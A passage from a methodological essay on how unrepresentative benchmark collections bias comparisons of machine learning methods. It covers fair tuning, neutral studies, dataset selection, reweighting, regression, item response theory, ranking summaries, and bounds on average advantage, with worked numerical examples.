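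### Equal tuning and hidden data

Running every method on every data set removes the confounding described in the previous section, but the comparison is still unfair if one method receives more care. *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2012) describes a common way this happens. Researchers look for a programming error when their own method does badly, but tend to accept the result when a competing method does badly.

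Equal tuning can mean equal numbers of settings or equal time. Suppose one method trains in a minute and another in half an hour. With 50 settings each, the first needs 50 minutes and the second 25 hours. With five hours each, the first can try 300 settings and the second ten. Equal time suits a claim about what practitioners can achieve in limited time, while a claim about each method's best performance requires trying enough settings for both. McElfresh and colleagues found that light tuning sometimes changes the score more than the choice between trees and networks does, so the definition of equal tuning can matter a great deal.

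Hiding data until the methods are final stops developers from adapting a method to the collection. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* kept its test rows sealed until the plan was frozen. This prevents tuning on the test rows, but developers can still adapt a method to a data set if they have seen its other rows. Preventing that requires hiding whole data sets. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* used a fixed formula based on each data set's name and source to assign about half of the data sets to exploration and half to confirmation, so the author could not move an inconvenient data set to the other half.

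New data sets can serve the same purpose. Middlehurst et al. (2024) tested leading time-series classifiers on 30 problems that were not in the standard archive, and the two best methods led on both the old and the new problems. This is good evidence that these methods had not merely adapted to the archive. But hidden data sets lose their value once developers have seen them, so a benchmark needs a steady supply of new ones.

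### Neutral comparison studies

Boulesteix and Eugster call a study neutral if its main purpose is the comparison itself, its authors have no strong stake in any of the methods, and they choose the scores, methods and data sets rationally. Boulesteix and Eugster recommend using standard sampling methods to draw the data sets from a set that represents the field.

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) measured how neutrality affects comparisons of methods for cleaning data from a chip that records chemical marks on DNA. For 19 pairs of methods, they compared the paper that introduced the newer method with later papers whose authors had developed neither.

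| Who made the comparison | Comparisons | Newer method ranked better |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the newer method | 19 | 94.7% |
| Authors of neither method | 77 | 64.3% |

Real progress cannot explain the gap, because both rows cover the same pairs of methods. The newer methods did tend to be better, but the papers that introduced them exaggerated how reliably they were better. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because pairs that appeared in many later papers count more in the second row and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. The study also cannot separate the effect of the choice of data sets from the effects of unequal tuning or a convenient choice of score.

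Neutral authors may know some of the methods less well than the people who developed them, and journals have often shown little interest in studies that don't propose a new method. Neutrality also doesn't change which data sets are available, so a team with no preference among the methods will get the same biases as other teams if it downloads the usual ones.

### Selection for coverage

Another approach is to measure the properties of every candidate data set and select ones that are spread across the range. Cenikj, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *SELECTOR*, did this for optimisation problems, in which an algorithm searches for the lowest value of a function. They started with three algorithms and 222 problems from five standard collections. Particle swarm was the best algorithm on two collections, differential evolution was the best on another, and there were no significant differences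 on the remaining two. An author could therefore have reached any of these conclusions by choosing a particular collection.

The researchers described each problem by 63 numerical features, such as how scattered its good solutions are, and grouped similar problems into clusters. The first attempt put 190 of the 222 problems in one cluster and left six clusters with a single problem each. They divided the large cluster into ten, for a total of 21 clusters, and took the problem nearest the centre of each. On these 21 problems, the only significant difference was between particle swarm and the third algorithm, CMA-ES. They repeated the selection 15 times with other representatives and got almost the same results every time.

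This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six clusters that contain only one problem supply the same six problems to every selection. A test on only 21 problems will also often miss a real difference, and it can miss it in selection after selection. On all 222 problems, particle swarm was better than both of the methods it was compared with.

Time-series researchers have a practical reason to want such a selection, because they have tested more than 100 new algorithms on widely varying subsets of the older archive of 30 problems with parallel series. In 2025, they tested new algorithms on 19 of the 30 on average, and those working on foundation models often used the same ten. Eftimov, Petelin and colleagues (2022), in *Less is more*, describe time-series data sets by many features and propose a set spread evenly over the resulting space. They warn that tuning a method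 on only one part of this space can be harmful unless that is the aim. Middlehurst and colleagues recommend a core subset of their new archive for routine work, partly because more than 75% of the full archive is motion data and medical signals.

#### Even coverage and the target population

Selecting data sets to cover the feature space evenly gives each region the same weight, regardless of how many real problems it contains. In the optimisation study, the large cluster contained 86% of the problems but supplied ten of the 21 selected, or 48%. The six isolated problems rose from 3% of the full pool to 29% of the selection. If method A leads method B by 1 point in the large cluster and trails by 3 points elsewhere, A is ahead by 0.4 points on the full pool but behind by 1.1 points on the selection.

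The full pool may also be unrepresentative. If isolated problems are more common in practice than in the pool, a selection that covers the problem space evenly may represent practice better than the full pool does. But this would be luck, because the selection procedure uses no information about which problems are common in practice.

Researchers who have a sample from the target population can use the same features to match a collection to it. *Assessing the Generalizability of a Performance Predictive Model* (2023) clusters the problems from several collections together and calculates what share of each collection falls in each cluster. If the target sample is split 60%, 30% and 10% across three clusters, a collection of 20 data sets should contain 12, six and two from those clusters. Even coverage would take about seven from each. Matching works only if the features are related to the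 methods' advantages. Even coverage remains useful for finding out where each method fails, as long as researchers report results by region and do not treat the overall average as an estimate of $\Delta$.

### Smaller collections that keep the ranking

A large collection may be too expensive to run for every new model. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tested whether a few well-chosen data sets can reproduce the ranking from a whole pool. Their main method, farthest-first selection, starts with the data set whose features are furthest from the average. It then repeatedly adds the data set

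$$j^*=\arg\max_{j\notin S}\ \min_{i\in S}\ d(x_j,x_i),$$

where $S$ is the current selection, $x_j$ contains the features of data set $j$ and $d$ is a distance. In words, it adds the data set that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the selection. The features come from the data, from short descriptions or from a few very simple methods outside the comparison, so the selection does not use the scores of the models that will be ranked.

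They started with complete score tables for three fields. In each of 200 trials, they took a random 80% of the data sets, selected two to 20 of them, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the full pool. The table shows the average rank correlation over these subset sizes, calculated from the areas they report.

| Field | Data sets in pool | Models | Random selection | Farthest-first |
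|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series classification | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Text representation | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

For time series, the best strategy reached a correlation of 0.95 with only five data sets. But random selection also did well, and for recommender systems careful selection did not improve the correlation. Gusev and Zaytsev attribute this to features that don't capture what makes the models differ. In a simulation that supports their explanation, farthest-first selection clearly beat random selection when the features reflected the models' relative performance, but barely did when the features were mostly noise.

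The figures for farthest-first selection are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever set of features worked best in each field. Someone with a new pool would have to choose the features without knowing the full ranking. An unlucky selection can also do worse than the averages suggest. A typical strategy needed 11 data sets for time series and 12 for text before the lower end of its 95% interval reached a correlation of 0.90. For recommender systems, no strategy reached that level with up to 20 data sets.

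A high correlation over 35 models does not guarantee that a subset identifies the best model. In the text experiment, farthest-first selection had a worse average mean reciprocal rank than random selection (0.44 versus 0.64). This score normally depends on how high the selection places the pool's best model. Such a subset is suitable for roughly ranking many models but not for deciding between the top two.

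The main objection is that a subset chosen to reproduce the pool's ranking also reproduces the pool's bias. In an earlier example, A trailed by 0.5 points in the population but led by 2 points in a collection where 80% of the data sets were of the type that suits it. A subset with four data sets of that type and one of the other would preserve that lead. Gusev and Zaytsev aim to reproduce the full pool's ranking and leave the wider population of data sets out of scope. Their method saves computing time, but researchers who want a representative result have to correct the pool before they shrink it.

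### A plan for hospital records

Suppose a health service with 125 hospitals wants a default method for making predictions from patient records, such as whether a patient will return within 30 days. A team that developed neither method compares a boosted-tree program (A) with a tabular foundation model (B).

The team first defines the target. Every hospital lists the outcomes it wants to predict. Each hospital will use the default for all its outcomes, so $\Delta$ is A's advantage in AUC, averaged over the outcomes at each hospital and then over the hospitals. The team decides that a lead of less than one point (0.01 in AUC) is too small to matter.

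A pilot at five randomly chosen hospitals, which then drop out, suggests that the advantage has a standard deviation of about 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point lead at the 5% level, the team needs roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times 2}{1}\right)^2\approx 31$$

hospitals, where 2.8 is the sum of the normal values for the significance level (1.96) and the 80% chance (0.84). It chooses 40 to be safe and draws them by size.

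| Hospital size | Remaining hospitals | Hospitals drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 72 | 24 |
| Medium | 36 | 12 |
| Large | 12 | 4 |

The team then draws one outcome at random from each hospital's list. If fewer than 50 patients had the outcome in the test period, the team draws another from the same hospital, and the final claim excludes outcomes that rare. Hospitals that share a patient database count as one in the original list of hospitals.

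The team also keeps a registry of the data sets. *MS-MLB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing multiple sclerosis from blood samples, recommends recording each data set's source, size, labels and role, so that nobody accidentally uses the same patients for both development and validation.

Each method trains on older records and predicts newer ones. If the hospitals want predictions for new patients, the team removes from the test set anyone who also appears in the training set. Otherwise a method may score well by recognising individuals. Removing these patients requires reliable identifiers, which published data do not always provide in a convenient form. For a well-known set of voice recordings from UCI, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) had to recover each speaker's identity from the names of the recordings.

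Both methods get two hours of tuning per data set on the same machine. If one of them cannot handle a table, it is given the score of a simple logistic regression on that table, so the hospital stays in the comparison. A data manager outside the team withholds the 40 tables from the team until the code for both methods is final. The people who check suspicious results see the methods labelled only as X and Y.

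With 40 hospitals and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval extends about 0.64 points on either side of the mean. If A leads by 0.2 points, the interval runs from −0.44 to +0.84, and the health service can choose the cheaper method, because any difference is probably below one point. If A leads by 1.5 points, the interval runs from +0.86 to +2.14, which is good evidence that A is better.

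Refusals could still bias the result. Suppose ten of the 40 hospitals decline to take part, mostly because their records are incomplete. The team can replace them with others of the same size, but the new sample will contain too few incomplete records and may favour the method that handles them worse. The team should therefore publish how many hospitals refused and ask them for a few basic facts, such as their share of missing values, so that it can reweight the results.

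## Adjusting the analysis for an unrepresentative collection

Researchers can correct some of the bias from an unbalanced collection after the methods have run, but each correction rests on an assumption that they cannot confirm from the scores alone.

### Reweighting

Reweighting gives each type of data set its share in the target population instead of its share in the collection. If $W_h$ is the share of type $h$ in the target and $\bar\delta_h$ is A's average advantage on the data sets of that type, the estimate is

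$$\hat\Delta=\sum_h W_h\,\bar\delta_h .$$

In the earlier example of two types, A led by 3 points on type 1 and trailed by 2 points on type 2. Type 1 made up 80% of the collection but 30% of the population, so the plain average was +2.0 points. Weighting each type by its share of the population gives 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5 points, the true average for the population. Each type 1 data set then has a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each type 2 data set has a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5.

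Reweighting works only if the researchers know the target shares and if, within each type, a data set's chance of inclusion is unrelated to A's advantage on it. Suppose that half of the type 2 problems are clean tables, on which A trails by 1 point, and half are messy ones, on which it trails by 3. If the collection includes only the clean tables, reweighting gives 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.2 points, and A still appears better.

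The target shares are easiest to find when the target is another list of questions. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions for language models in different styles. Some rewrites failed, and because the chance of success depended on difficulty, the new set could contain too many easy questions. The paper therefore grouped questions by the average score of all the models and gave each group the same share of the new set as it had in the original. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar correction after fixing some errors in Enigmata, a collection of puzzles. It weighted the old accuracy on each family of puzzles by the family's size in the corrected version. The paper calls the comparison approximate because it did not run the old models on the corrected puzzles.

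For most collections of data sets, no such list exists, but researchers can try several plausible sets of shares. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) does this for 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It first weights all subjects equally, then weights them by their number of questions, and finally doubles the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The best model scores 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6% respectively, but its lead over the second-best model stays between 9.8 and 10.7 points and the ranking does not change.

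Another option is to give every group of tasks the same total weight. *VOTE’N’RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues) offers this as part of a toolkit for ranking models. This weighting stops a large family of similar tasks from dominating the result, but it fits the target only if the groups are equally common or equally important there.

#### The cost of large weights

Reweighting increases the standard error, because the result depends heavily on a few data sets with large weights. If the advantage has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each type and the collection has $n_h$ data sets of type $h$, then

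$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta)=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2}{n_h}} .$$

The table applies this to three collections of 25 data sets, with $\sigma$ = 2 points. The last column shows how many data sets in the right proportions would give the same standard error.

| Type 1 | Type 2 | Weight of each type 2 data set | Standard error | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 25 |
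| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.64 | 10 |
| 24 | 1 | 17.5 | 1.41 | 2 |

In the last row, a single data set determines 70% of the estimate. The true uncertainty could be larger than 1.41 points, because one data set gives no information about how much the advantage varies within type 2.

Reweighting is worthwhile in the second row, where it removes a bias of 2.5 points but raises the standard error only from 0.40 to 0.64. But if A's advantage were +0.3 points on type 1 and −0.2 on type 2, the bias would be only 0.25 points. The plain average would then have a typical error of 0.47 points, below the 0.64 for the reweighted average, so reweighting would make the estimate worse.

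A compromise is to make the weights less extreme, which statisticians call tempering. In an experiment on deliberately biased samples from a registry, *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) found that tempering seemed to help in small samples but not in larger ones. This makes sense, because tempering brings back some of the bias, which does not shrink as the sample grows. In the collection with 20 data sets of type 1 and five of type 2, raising each weight to the power of 0.75 lowers the standard error from 0.64 to 0.55, but it moves the expected estimate from −0.5 to +0.14 points, so A appears better again.

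#### Missing types

As noted earlier, reweighting cannot recover a type that is absent from the collection. If there were no type 2 data sets, researchers would know only that

$$\Delta=0.3\times 3+0.7\times\delta_2 ,$$

where $\delta_2$ is A's unknown advantage on type 2. This is −0.5 points if $\delta_2$ is −2, and +1.6 points if $\delta_2$ is +1. Without outside knowledge of $\delta_2$, the most they can do is work out bounds for $\Delta$.

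*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for test questions, placing each one on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. If an improvement affects only a range of difficulty that falls between two neighbouring questions, no statistical test can reliably detect it, however often the models answer the existing questions. The remedy is to write new questions. Adding three to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

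They also derive a limit on the distortion that the wrong mix of difficulties can cause:

$$|\text{benchmark lead}-\text{target lead}|\le L\,W_1 .$$

$W_1$ is the average distance the questions would have to move along the scale to match the target, and $L$ is the steepest rate at which one model's lead over another changes with difficulty. If $L$ is 10 points per full length of the scale and $W_1$ is 0.1 of that length, the distortion is at most one point, so a model that leads by more than one point in the target population must also lead on the benchmark.

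Sun and colleagues propose an even spread of difficulties as a neutral default for people who know nothing about the target. With this default as the target, $W_1$ was at least 0.1 for ten of the 25 benchmarks they examined. These ten may still represent real use well, since real questions need not be evenly spread.

### Modelling the advantage

Types are a crude description of data sets that differ in size, number of columns and many other ways. A regression can use several such features at once:

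$$\delta_d=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{d1}+\dots+\beta_kx_{dk}+u_d+\varepsilon_d .$$

Here $\delta_d$ is the measured advantage on data set $d$, and $x_{d1}$ to $x_{dk}$ are its features. The random term $u_d$ is the part of the true advantage that the features do not explain, and $\varepsilon_d$ is noise within the data set. To estimate $\Delta$, researchers put the target population's average feature values into the fitted equation.

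With a single feature that is 0 for type 1 and 1 for type 2, this gives the same answer as reweighting. The fitted values are $\beta_0=3$ and $\beta_1=-5$, and the feature averages 0.7 in the population, so the estimate is 3 − 5 × 0.7 = −0.5 points.

The model can also predict the result for a particular problem. With 20 data sets of type 1 and five of type 2, it predicts that A will trail B by 2 points on a new type 2 problem. If the standard deviation of 2 points within each type comes entirely from real differences between problems, the prediction has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and B has roughly an 80% chance of beating A. Without $u_d$ in the model, the prediction would look far too certain.

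This flexibility requires an assumption about the shape of the relation. Suppose A trails by 1 point on tables with 1,000 rows and leads by 1 point on tables with 10,000. If the difference changes linearly with the logarithm of the number of rows, A should lead by 3 points at 100,000 rows and 5 points at a million. If the collection has no tables that large, these figures depend on the assumption of linearity, and the real lead might level off or disappear.

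#### A model for survival analysis

The comparison of survival methods by Dening and colleagues shows how such a model works on real scores. They took 43 data sets from a public repository and added six from other sources to cover neglected fields and sizes. The data sets have 26 to 100,000 subjects and 3 to 15,500 variables. The ten methods are five neural networks, three tree-based methods and two versions of the Cox model, the classical linear method in this field. The researchers tuned each method separately for each of three scores.

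Apart from the terms for the tuning criterion, their model for the score of method $i$ on data set $k$ is

$$y_{ik}=\beta_0+\alpha_i+x_k^{\top}\gamma+x_k^{\top}\theta_i+u_k .$$

The four features in $x_k$ are the number of subjects, the number of variables, the length of the observation period and the share of subjects whose event was never observed. The model uses logarithms for the first three. The coefficients $\gamma$ describe how the features affect all methods, and $\theta_i$ describes how they affect method $i$ in particular. Subtracting the equations for two methods gives A's advantage:

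$$y_{Ak}-y_{Bk}=(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+x_k^{\top}(\theta_A-\theta_B).$$

The random term $u_k$ cancels, so the model assumes that the four features explain all the real variation in the advantage.

XGBoost and two of the neural networks, DeepHit and SurvTRACE, gained the most from having more subjects. Several networks did worse with more variables. Increasing the logarithm of the number of variables by one standard deviation worsened the Brier score (squared error, averaged over time) by 0.026 for DeepHit and by 0.027 for CoxKAN, another network. Dening and colleagues recommend a regularised Cox model as the default for small and medium-sized data sets, and DeepHit, DeepSurv or XGBoost for large ones.

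The variance breakdown discussed earlier is not very informative about A's advantage, because the combined share of method, tuning criterion and features (52.6% for the Brier score) includes $\gamma$, which cancels along with $u_k$. The differences between the methods' $\theta$ coefficients are more useful to someone with a particular data set.

About a tenth of the 1,470 planned experiments failed, mostly on data sets with many subjects or variables, and the main analysis left them out. Repeating the analysis on only the data sets that every method completed did not change the main findings. This is reassuring for ordinary data sets, but the repeated analysis excludes many of the largest ones, where users may care most about whether a method finishes.

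Dening and colleagues acknowledge that their collection still consists mostly of small and medium-sized data sets. They conclude that an overall ranking reflects the collection more than the methods, and recommend reporting results separately for different kinds of data, which lets readers apply their own weights.

#### Too many features

A regression with many features and few data sets will fit patterns that do not exist. Suppose researchers have 20 data sets and ten features unrelated to A's advantage. The regression will, on average, explain 10/19, or 53%, of the variation in the advantage. Its errors on new data sets will typically be about 50% larger than those from predicting the average advantage every time. With 49 data sets and four features, as in the survival study, a regression would explain only 8% of the variation on average if the features were irrelevant, and its errors would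 be about 5% larger.

Testing features one at a time does not remove the problem. If researchers test 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems significant. They should therefore choose a few features before seeing the scores, or use a method that shrinks weakly supported coefficients towards zero.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) is an extreme case, with 5,896 tasks for AI agents but only 16 rows of scores. The researchers predicted scores on some tasks from scores on others within each benchmark, because they judged that using all the tasks at once would overfit. Their predictions beat a simple average on 41 of 53 benchmarks.

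### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each person who answers. In machine learning, the methods or models take the place of the people, and the items may be questions or test examples. In the simplest version, a method with ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

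$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}} .$$

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower.

Item response theory is useful when methods were tested on different items. Suppose method A correctly answers 73% of a set of items with difficulty −1, and method B correctly answers 62% of a set with difficulty 1. A has the better raw score, but its estimated ability is about 0 and B's is about 1.5. To put both sets on one scale, researchers need methods that were tested on items from both, just as they need shared data sets to compare methods in an incomplete table.

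Estimating difficulty also requires methods of varied ability, because an item that every method answers correctly could be slightly easy or extremely easy. For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues therefore chose 12 language models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and ran each up to 32 times per item. They also checked that leaving out any one model did not change the difficulty estimates much.

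Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2021) applied a fuller version of the theory to OpenML-CC18, a collection of 72 classification data sets that succeeded the OpenML100. Their formula was

$$c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} .$$

The guessing parameter $c$ is the chance that a method with very low ability gets the item right. The discrimination $a$ measures how sharply the item separates strong methods from weak ones. A negative $a$ means weak methods do better on the item than strong ones, which can be a sign of a wrong label.

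One study treated each test example like an exam question and estimated each method's ability separately on each data set. Each data set then served as a tournament in which the method with the higher estimated ability won each match, and the chess rating system Glicko-2 combined the results. Random forests ranked highest. Only about 10% of the data sets were difficult, and a subset containing half of them was as useful for evaluating methods as the whole collection.

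A method's final rating depends on which data sets the tournaments use, so the procedure does not support Cardoso and colleagues' interpretation of the rating as "innate ability", independent of the data sets. The procedure gives more credit for hard examples within a data set, but if the collection contains too many data sets that suit random forests, random forests will still win too many tournaments.

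A more basic limit is that a model with one ability per method assumes that different methods never suit different problems. If A has the higher ability, the simplest version implies that A is more likely than B to be right on every item, and so does the fuller version if every discrimination is positive. Neither can then describe a population in which A is better on type 1 and B on type 2, which is the situation that causes bias, although item response theory can still correct for a collection that is too easy or too hard.

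In the agent benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, a single dimension explained 67.1% of the variance in scores across whole benchmarks but only 32.0% across tasks. Assuming a single underlying ability therefore seems more reasonable for broad averages than for individual tasks. A statistical model with several abilities can allow for differences that a single ability doesn't capture, but it has more parameters to estimate from the same scores.

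### Mean score, mean rank and wins

The winner can also depend on how researchers summarise the table. The following accuracies produce a different winner under each of three common summaries.

| Data set | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 89 | **90** | 80 |
| 2 | 83 | 84 | **85** | 75 |
| 3 | 79 | 78 | **80** | 70 |
| 4 | 74 | **75** | 70 | 71 |
| 5 | **80** | 70 | 65 | 66 |
| Mean score | **80.8** | 79.2 | 78.0 | 72.4 |
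| Mean rank | 2.2 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Share of first places | 20% | 20% | **60%** | 0% |

A has the best mean because of its large lead on data set 5. B has the best mean rank because it never ranks below third. C comes first most often but last on two data sets.

The term "win rate" can mean the share of first places, as in the table, or the average share of rivals that a method beats. The second meaning always gives the same order as the mean rank. With $M$ methods and no ties, a method in place $r$ beats $M-r$ of its $M-1$ rivals, so its average win rate is

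$$\frac{M-\text{mean rank}}{M-1} .$$

For B, this is (4 − 2)/3, or 67%. Tschalzev and colleagues found that Elo also gives almost the same order as these two on TabArena, so showing all three on a leaderboard adds little information.

The right summary depends on the decision. The mean score, which estimates $\Delta$, suits someone for whom a point of accuracy is worth the same on every problem, while the share of first places suits someone who wants the method most likely to be best. The two measures can differ greatly on TabArena. The neural network RealMLP ranked first when the leaderboard was published, but in the later analysis by Tschalzev and colleagues it matched the best result on only two of the 51 data sets. Its average was good mainly because it had few bad results.

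Mean scores are hard to interpret when the data sets use different scales, as they do in forecasting. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) therefore divide each model's error by that of a simple baseline and take the geometric mean of these ratios over 100 forecasting tasks. If a model's error is half the baseline's on one task and twice the baseline's on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, whereas their arithmetic mean is 1.25. Unlike the mean rank, the geometric mean reflects the size of each difference and does not change when someone adds another model.

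None of these summaries corrects for the make-up of the collection. Energy, cloud computing and retail supply 66 of the 96 data sets in fev-bench (69%), but 13 of the 50 in TIME, another forecasting benchmark (26%). A model that does unusually well in these three fields will look better on fev-bench than on TIME, whichever summary the researchers choose. They could reweight any of the summaries, including the mean rank, to match a target mix of data sets.

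### Diverse collections and irrelevant changes

Method D in the table above is worse than A and B on every data set, but including it changes which method has the best mean rank. Without D, C is best with a mean rank of 1.8, ahead of B at 2.0. Adding D moves C down a place on data sets 4 and 5, which raises its mean rank to 2.2 and makes B the best, still at 2.0.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) study how strongly such irrelevant changes affect real benchmarks. They compare a benchmark to an election in which tasks are voters and models are candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. One condition is that adding a candidate must not change the order of the others.

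For benchmarks that use average win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top 20% of the models and searched for weaker models that would change the order of the top models when added. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks, adding weaker models could move at least one top model by at least half the length of the ranking.

For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt's irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's labels with random ones. This keeps the expected order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them. If half of the labels are random, a lead of 10 points becomes 5. Adding noise to a task therefore affects the overall ranking in the same way as reducing the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that changed the ranking most, and allowed at least 99% of a task's labels to be random.

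Diversity was measured as how much the tasks' rankings of the models disagree, from 0 if the rankings are identical to 1 if they look random.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that switched order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |

Diversity and this kind of sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across those that use win rates.

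This relation is partly a matter of logic, since no choice of weights can change the overall ranking if every task ranks the models in the same order. The weights matter more when the tasks disagree more. The percentages in the table come from a search for the worst case, with some tasks weighted a hundred times as heavily as others, so realistic changes in the weights would usually have less effect.

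Making a collection less diverse to stabilise its ranking would be a mistake. Zhang and Hardt point out that copying one task many times gives a perfectly stable benchmark, but its result may be wrong for every other kind of problem. When methods rank differently on different kinds of task, researchers have to decide how much each kind should count. If they use an unweighted average, each kind counts in proportion to how many of its tasks are in the collection.

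*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) replies that Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle than it seems, because real rankings do not take every possible form. It studies pairwise majority, a rule that puts one model above another if more voters prefer it. This rule can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But a cycle cannot arise if the models can be placed along a line so that each voter has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. The rule then gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model cannot change the order of the others.

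They tested this condition on MMLU, with measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%), so it is realistic but far from guaranteed. These results concern conflicts between measures on the same subject and do not show how often the condition would hold with data sets as the voters.

In the example with four methods, pairwise majority gives the consistent order C, B, A, D, and removing D does not change the order of the other three. But C beats B only because it wins on data sets 1, 2 and 3, which make up 60% of the table. If problems like these make up only 40% of the target population, B beats C.

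## Which conclusions survive an unrepresentative collection

An unrepresentative collection can give the wrong average advantage and still support other conclusions from the same scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats every inference from benchmark scores as a measurement plus assumptions that together imply the conclusion. It compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because one faulty step can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold.

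### What each conclusion assumes

All the conclusions in the table below require a sound measurement on each data set, with fair tuning and enough test examples not used in training. They differ in what else they require.

| Conclusion | Further premises |
|---|---|
| A is not always better than B | The data set is one of the problems the claim covers |
| A can solve this kind of problem | The data set really poses that problem |
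| A is better on one kind of problem | Fair coverage of that kind |
| A is better on average | Fair coverage of every kind and known shares, or a bound on the advantage elsewhere |
| A will win on new kinds | New kinds resemble the ones tried |

One data set is enough to refute the claim that method A is always better than method B. If someone claims that A beats B on every medical table, and B leads by 5 points on one such table with a standard error of 1.4, the claim is almost certainly false. Choosing data sets selectively makes an estimate of average performance unreliable, but it is a legitimate way to look for counterexamples, provided the critic allows for luck. If A and B were equally good on 100 independent data sets, B would still have a 90% chance of leading by at least two standard errors on at least one of them. A lead of 3.6 standard errors, as in this example, would turn up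 in such a search only about 2% of the time.

One data set can also show that a method can work, but only if doing well on it requires solving the problem in question. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues describe classifiers that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, and the classifiers relied on the drain. Without those images, performance fell by more than 20%.

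Showing that no method can work takes much more evidence. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used surveys of more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that these results would show that life outcomes are unpredictable only if the models were diverse enough, the data set was large enough and the surveys had measured the relevant facts.

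A conditional claim, such as "A is better on tables with fewer than 10,000 rows", requires only that the collection represent small tables fairly. A collection can still fail to do this, for example if nearly all its small tables are medical and A does unusually well on medical data.

Many papers use too few data sets to support more than the first three claims in the table. Liao and colleagues counted the data sets in 103 papers from major conferences between 2016 and 2021. The average was 4.1, and more than 65% of the papers used three or fewer.

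### A bound on the average

A claim about the average can survive without data on every kind of problem if the missing part is small or the methods cannot differ much there. Suppose the collection represents a share $q$ of the target population, and A's average advantage on that part is $D$. Call the average advantage on the rest $\delta_{\text{rest}}$. Then

$$\Delta=qD+(1-q)\,\delta_{\text{rest}} .$$

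If $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ lies between $-L$ and $L$, it follows that

$$qD-(1-q)L\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;qD+(1-q)L .$$

A is better on average whenever the lower limit is above zero, which means

$$L<\frac{qD}{1-q} .$$

With $q=0.6$ and $D=3$ points, A's lead is safe if $L$ is below 4.5 points. If $L$ is 4, the population average lies between +0.2 and +3.4 points. If $L$ is 6, it lies between −0.6 and +4.2, and B may be better. The limit rises quickly with the share that the collection represents:

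| Share $q$ | Largest safe $L$ when $D=3$ |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 3.0 points |
| 60% | 4.5 points |
| 80% | 12 points |
| 90% | 27 points |

The first row matches the earlier example with two types of data sets. A researcher with only type 1 data sets would have had to show that A trailed by less than 1.3 points on type 2 to trust A's lead, but A actually trailed by 2 points there.

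The bound treats $D$ as exact. If $D$ is 3 points with a standard error of 0.5, a cautious reader would use the lower end of its 95% interval, about 2 points. At $q=0.6$, this reduces the largest safe $L$ from 4.5 to 3.

Bounding A's share of wins requires no assumption about $L$, because its share on the problems that the collection doesn't represent must lie between 0% and 100%. If A wins on a share $w$ of the problems that the collection represents, its share in the population lies between $qw$ and $qw+(1-q)$. With $q=0.6$ and $w=0.9$, that is 54% to 94%, so A wins on most problems regardless of its results on the rest. With $w=0.8$, the lower limit is 48%, so A could win on fewer than half.

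#### Arguing for q

The best way to justify a value of $q$ is to count problems. For example, an insurer might list its 50 prediction problems and find that 30 are tables with fewer than 100,000 independent rows, like those in the collection. It could then set $q$ at 0.6.

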